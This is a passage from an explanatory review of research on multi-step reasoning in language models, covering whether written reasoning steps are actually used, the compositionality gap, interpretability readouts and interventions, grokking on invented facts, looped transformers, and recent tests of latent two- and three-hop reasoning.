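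In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 76.9% of the written steps passed. Inserting the same activations at a random place produced the predicted answer 11.3% of the time, while altering the fact in the puzzle produced it 83% of the time, roughly the highest rate the method could detect. In most cases, then, the model used the written step to reach the answer, which is connected reasoning in the ordinary sense.

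The usual test, editing the words, gave a higher figure of 88.2%, overstating how much the answer depended on the written steps by about 11 points overall and by 20 on two-step puzzles. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B passed 54.8% of the time at its best layer. Its rate fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones, so its written steps produced the answer less often as the puzzles got longer.

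The figures cover only runs in which the model gave the right answer in the right format, which were 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller. Both models are very small by current standards, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane warn that two models can show a trend but not establish a general law. The puzzles are also more likely than HotpotQA questions to make a model rely on its written steps, because following the chain is nearly the only way to solve a puzzle about invented names. On the bonobo question, a model could instead pick the only animal in the text or answer from memory, and nobody has yet run this test on questions that allow those shortcuts.

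## Whether models combine memorised facts internally

A language model can answer the bonobo question without any text if it memorised both facts during training. Researchers then can't test it by deleting paragraphs or replacing distractors, but they can still ask the sub-questions separately, choose questions that can't be answered by skipping a step, examine the network's internal state, or train a small model on invented facts so that they know exactly what it has seen. In most of this work the model has to answer immediately, because writing out a step would put the intermediate answer into the text. Researchers call reasoning without written steps *latent* reasoning.

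### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues named the typical failure in 2022, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. The *compositionality gap* is the share of questions a model gets wrong although it answers every sub-question correctly:

gap = (every sub-question right, whole question wrong) / (every sub-question right).

Among the GPT-3 models of the time, larger models recalled more single facts but did not combine a larger share of them, so the gap did not shrink with size.

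The same calculation gave 18% for DFGN and 38% for Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA questions, but those models had the text in front of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, asked two open models to answer from memory. Their questions came from MQuAKE, a benchmark with two to four steps per question and annotated intermediate answers. They don't report the gap, but it follows from their counts:

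| Steps | GPT-J-6B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% (298 of 531) | 41% (420 of 1,029) |
| 3 | 73% (366 of 499) | 59% (477 of 807) |
| 4 | 81% (178 of 220) | 59% (397 of 672) |

Llama3-8B, the newer model, did better at every length, but it still missed two in five of the two-step questions for which it could supply each fact separately.

The gap includes failures to recall a fact as well as failures to combine facts. A model may recall that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee when asked directly, but not when the question only describes the animal. In that case, it may never have reached the step of combining facts. The gap can also understate how often models fail to combine facts, because a model that reaches the right answer by a shortcut counts as having combined them.

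### Questions that leave no shortcut

Suppose a question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended method is to recall that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, so her name appears with "United States" on many web pages, and a model could answer correctly from that association alone. It could also ignore her name and answer with a country that has often hosted the Games.

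Sohee Yang and colleagues (a different team from the makers of HotpotQA) designed a test in 2024 to exclude both routes:

1. They drop a question if its starting entity and its answer may have occurred together in the training text.
2. They drop it if a model can guess the answer from part of the question, such as the words about the Olympics without Johansson.
3. The model has to answer immediately, with no written steps.
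4. They score only questions for which the model can supply both single facts.

The score is one minus the compositionality gap, measured on the remaining questions. It varied greatly with the type of bridge entity. The best models usually succeeded when the bridge was a country and nearly always failed when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. The average score therefore depends heavily on how many questions of each type a test contains.

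The first filter is the weakest part of the design because most developers of large models keep their training data private, so researchers have to estimate which names occurred together. Filtering still matters a great deal, since *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, reports that performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the direct shortcuts were removed.

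### Reading the intermediate answer and changing it

If a model really works out that the reserve protects the bonobo, some trace of the bonobo should exist inside the network before the answer does. After each layer, the network holds a vector for every token of the question, known as its *hidden state*. Researchers have two common ways to read one:

- The *logit lens* takes a hidden state h from a middle layer and applies the step that the network normally applies only after its last layer, roughly softmax(Uh), where U is the output matrix. The result is a probability for each token in the vocabulary. If "bonobo" scores highly at layer 5, the vector at that point already contains something like the bonobo.
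- *Patchscopes* copies the hidden state into a placeholder in a different prompt and lets the model continue. What the model then writes is evidence of what the vector contained.

In 2019, van Aken and colleagues tracked word vectors across the layers of BERT models fine-tuned for question answering, on datasets that included HotpotQA. The vectors of related entities clustered first, the question's vectors moved close to those of its supporting facts in later layers, and the answer's vectors separated from the rest near the end. Closeness between vectors doesn't show that the model used one fact to find another, even though these stages resemble a sequence of reasoning steps.

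The same objection applies to any readout of hidden states. The name of the reserve may call up "bonobo" simply because the two are associated, while the answer comes from somewhere else. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second step. A readout would have found the bridge entity in those models too, even when they failed to use it.

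Changing the hidden state is a stronger test. Liu and colleagues run the model normally, then run it again with random noise added to the name the question starts from. Finally, they repeat the normal run with a single activation, at token i and layer l, replaced by its value from the noisy run. The effect is the fall in the probability of the correct answer o:

IE(i, l) = P_clean(o) − P_patch(o).

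A large effect means the answer depended on that activation, but it doesn't show what the activation represented, since noise destroys all the information in a vector at once. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's test on written steps was more demanding because it swapped in the activations for a specific other name.

### Early layers, late layers

Based on such experiments, researchers proposed that a model's layers work through a question in order. Pan and colleagues trace much of this account to a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues, who used Patchscopes and found that early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it to complete the answer.

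The account also explains a common failure, in which the network finds the intermediate answer too late to look up the next fact. For example (with invented numbers), it might find "bonobo" at layer 20 but look up facts about animals in layers 10 to 18. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the network could run the layers in between again. This *back-patching* corrected some of the wrong answers. It is better evidence for the account than the readouts are, because it changed the answers.

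In another study that Pan and colleagues describe, errors often arose because the network represented the bridge entity so strongly in its upper layers that this entity outweighed the final answer. A model making this error would answer "bonobo" when asked for the bonobo's former name.

Liu and colleagues challenge the idea that models carry out the steps in order. They took the MQuAKE questions that each model answered correctly, along with all their sub-questions, and used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity could be read. If the steps happen in sequence, the first bridge entity should be readable at an earlier layer than the final answer. The table compares the first bridge entity, read at the last token of the starting name, with the final answer, read at the last token of the question.

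| Steps | GPT-J-6B, first bridge | GPT-J-6B, final answer | Llama3-8B, first bridge | Llama3-8B, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

The expected order holds in both models on two-step questions. On four-step questions, Llama3-8B's final answer appears before the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call *layer-order inversion*. The inversion is milder on three-step questions, where Llama3-8B's final answer appears after the first bridge entity but well before the second (4.64 against 7.41), although under the sequential account the network needs the second entity to find the answer.

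The averages are less clear-cut than the name suggests. GPT-J-6B does not show this reversal of the first bridge and the final answer at any length, and its four-step averages come from only 42 questions. Readings from early layers are also noisy, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and can match an entity by accident. They repeated the analysis with two filters, and the reversal on Llama3-8B's four-step questions still appeared with both.

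Liu and colleagues propose that the network recalls many candidate facts in its early layers and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant ones. The end of a question can make its answer more likely before the network has worked out the earlier steps. For the bonobo question, the words "former name" and "animal" might raise the probability of "pygmy chimpanzee" whether or not the network has identified the reserve's animal. This resembles type matching in supplied text, and MQuAKE's questions did not go through the filters that exclude such guesses. Liu and colleagues call the early signal "intuition-like" and think it can influence the final choice, but they do not treat it as the whole of the reasoning.

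Their interventions support this only for the weaker model, GPT-J-6B. Damaging its early activations at the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer more than damaging those at the starting name, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama3-8B, the starting name mattered much more. The stronger model seems to depend more on the start of the chain, even though its final answer can sometimes be read before the intermediate ones. Both models are small, and the sequential account is still a reasonable description of two-step questions, which provide most of the evidence for it.

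### Training on invented facts

Nobody can be certain which facts a model trained on the web saw together. Wang, Yue, Su and Sun avoided this problem in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) by training transformers from scratch on invented symbols. As Pan and colleagues summarise the result, the models learned to combine facts only through *grokking*, in which they fitted the training questions, trained for a long time with no sign of progress on new ones, and then began to answer those too. During the delay, a more efficient circuit that works out answers replaces one that stores them. *Weight decay*, a penalty that keeps weights small, favours the more efficient circuit.

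Models grokked sooner when the training set had more two-step examples for each single fact. Later work covered by the same survey found that the data required grows exponentially with the number of steps, though starting with easier questions reduces this requirement. Another study found that ordinary text often links too few facts to trigger grokking, and that adding invented two-step facts can make up for this.

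Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used a similar set-up to find out which new combinations a model can handle. Each invented entity has 20 relations, and each relation leads to another entity. They divided the facts into two groups. An eight-layer transformer saw every fact on its own, but it saw two-step questions made only from the first group. They then tested it on new two-step questions:

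| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Also seen in two-step questions | Also seen in two-step questions | Becomes perfect long after the model has fitted its training data |
| Seen only on its own | Also seen in two-step questions | Improves later still |
| Also seen in two-step questions | Seen only on its own | Stays near chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Stays near chance |

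The outcome depends on how the model learned the second fact. If this model had learned the bonobo's former name only as an isolated fact, it would fail on the question about the reserve, even if it knew both facts well.

To explain the successes, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to find that the bridge entity forms at layer 5. They then replaced its hidden state with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. For the bonobo, the replacement would be the vector that forms when the network answers another question about which animal lives where. Early in training the replacement usually led to a wrong answer, so the network did not yet represent an entity in one consistent way. The replacements began to work at about the time accuracy on new combinations rose. Vectors from the first group of facts became interchangeable before those from the second, matching the order in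 the table. Random noise in the same place damaged the answers, so the network was not ignoring that position.

The failures have to do with what the upper layers learn. When the model trains on a single fact, the lower layers find the answer from the words of the question, and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In a two-step question, the bridge entity appears at layer 5 as a vector, and the upper layers have to look up a fact about it. They learn to do this only for facts that served as the second step in training. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear map from layer 5 predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only pass the answer on. The fit was much worse for two-step questions.

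That evidence is still a readout, but they also tried a remedy. They trained only the upper layers a little further on the second group's facts, presented as hidden states instead of words, with no two-step questions. Accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially. The model could already combine facts, but it had stored some of them where the second step couldn't access them.

### Running the layers twice

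A *looped* transformer runs the same layers more than once, so a fact stored in them is still available on the second pass. Zhang and colleagues built one by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, and it answered all four kinds of new question well. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also reports that looped models learned to combine memorised facts, again after a grokking delay, and that more passes allowed longer chains. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a plain looped model combined facts in the second loop after 3,000 passes through the training data, but it was far from perfect on facts outside the trained combinations.

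These findings may depend on training models to predict only the answer. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies do this, whereas language models learn to predict every token. When they trained a standard transformer, a looped one and the DiscoLoop design to predict every token of an invented corpus, the models answered almost no two-step questions whose bridge entity was absent from the two-step training examples. Zhang and Chen then designed a looped model that passes the bridge entity to the second loop as an ordinary input token. Two of its three variants were almost perfect when trained on answers alone. When the model was trained to predict every token, its accuracy rose and then declined because it got worse at the second step, although it could still recall both facts.

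Some released models nevertheless use loops. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model that runs its middle layers three times for every token, so that it can reason more per token and reach answers in fewer tokens. Zhang and Chen's result comes from training on every token, so it is a reason not to assume that such a model also combines isolated facts.

Results on invented facts don't carry over directly to facts learned from ordinary text either. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. A natural fact has usually occurred in many contexts during pretraining, including some in which it followed from another fact, and the table above suggests why that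 would help. A failure on two invented facts may therefore understate what the same model can do with facts it learned in pretraining.

### Large models answering at once

Scale matters even when models don't need to recall facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly pretrained models on a two-step question with all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences give people's birth years, three more say that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and the question asks for a birth year. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt.

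Much larger models can do more, and can do it from memory. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested several in an early 2026 post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). Greenblatt chose facts that are unlikely to appear together, and question templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided descriptions such as "the 17th US president", which a model may have seen so often that they function as names.

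| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler is a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. It contains no information about the answer but gives the network more positions at which to compute before it responds. On four-step questions, every model performed at or near chance.

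These scores contradict the older impression that models combine memorised facts almost only through shortcuts. GPT-4 barely exceeded the guessing baseline, while Gemini 3 Pro, released less than three years later, answered most of the two-step questions. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher. But the compositionality gap has not closed. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the whole questions when it could write out its reasoning. When it could not, it did worse than Opus 4, so its compositionality gap on two-step questions was more than two thirds.

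The Gemini 3 Pro scores are less certain because nobody outside Google can switch off the model's hidden reasoning, so Greenblatt started each response for the model and marked it wrong if any reasoning came back. He puts the chance that unseen reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The model scored near chance on four-step questions, which is evidence against inflation, since hidden reasoning should have let it solve those too.

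On a subset limited to better-known facts about elements and US states, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A model's score therefore depends partly on how readily it recalls the particular facts in the test, as the difference between countries and years had already suggested.

The gain from filler suggests that models don't fail only because they run out of layers. The filler tokens are fixed in advance, so the network can't feed what it computes at one token into the bottom layers at the next. They add room for parallel work without making the network deeper. If the only problem were finding the bonobo too late, counting to 300 shouldn't help. Some failures probably come from weak recall, which extra positions can strengthen.

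Models find it harder to use one result to look up another fact than to add two facts together. In January 2023 Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps, and posed two test questions for 2026. The easier one asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one adds Euler's age at death to the number of faces on a cube and asks which element has that atomic number. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time, and Opus 4.5 never did.

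Greenblatt then wrote larger sets of both kinds of question. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% on the sums and 36.0% when it also had to name the element with that atomic number, and Opus 4.5 fell from 85.7% to 7.3%. A model can look up the two numbers in a sum independently, but it needs their total before it can look up the element. Adding this one dependent step cut both models' scores by more than half.

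Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 the facts for each step as tables in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered two- and three-step questions perfectly and more than three quarters of the four-step ones, still without writing out any reasoning. This task needs only exact matching between tables, so it is much easier than a question about the bonobo. But the result shows that the network can carry an intermediate answer through several steps in one pass, and that its difficulty with the memorised versions lies largely in retrieving a fact from its weights using a key it has only just worked out.
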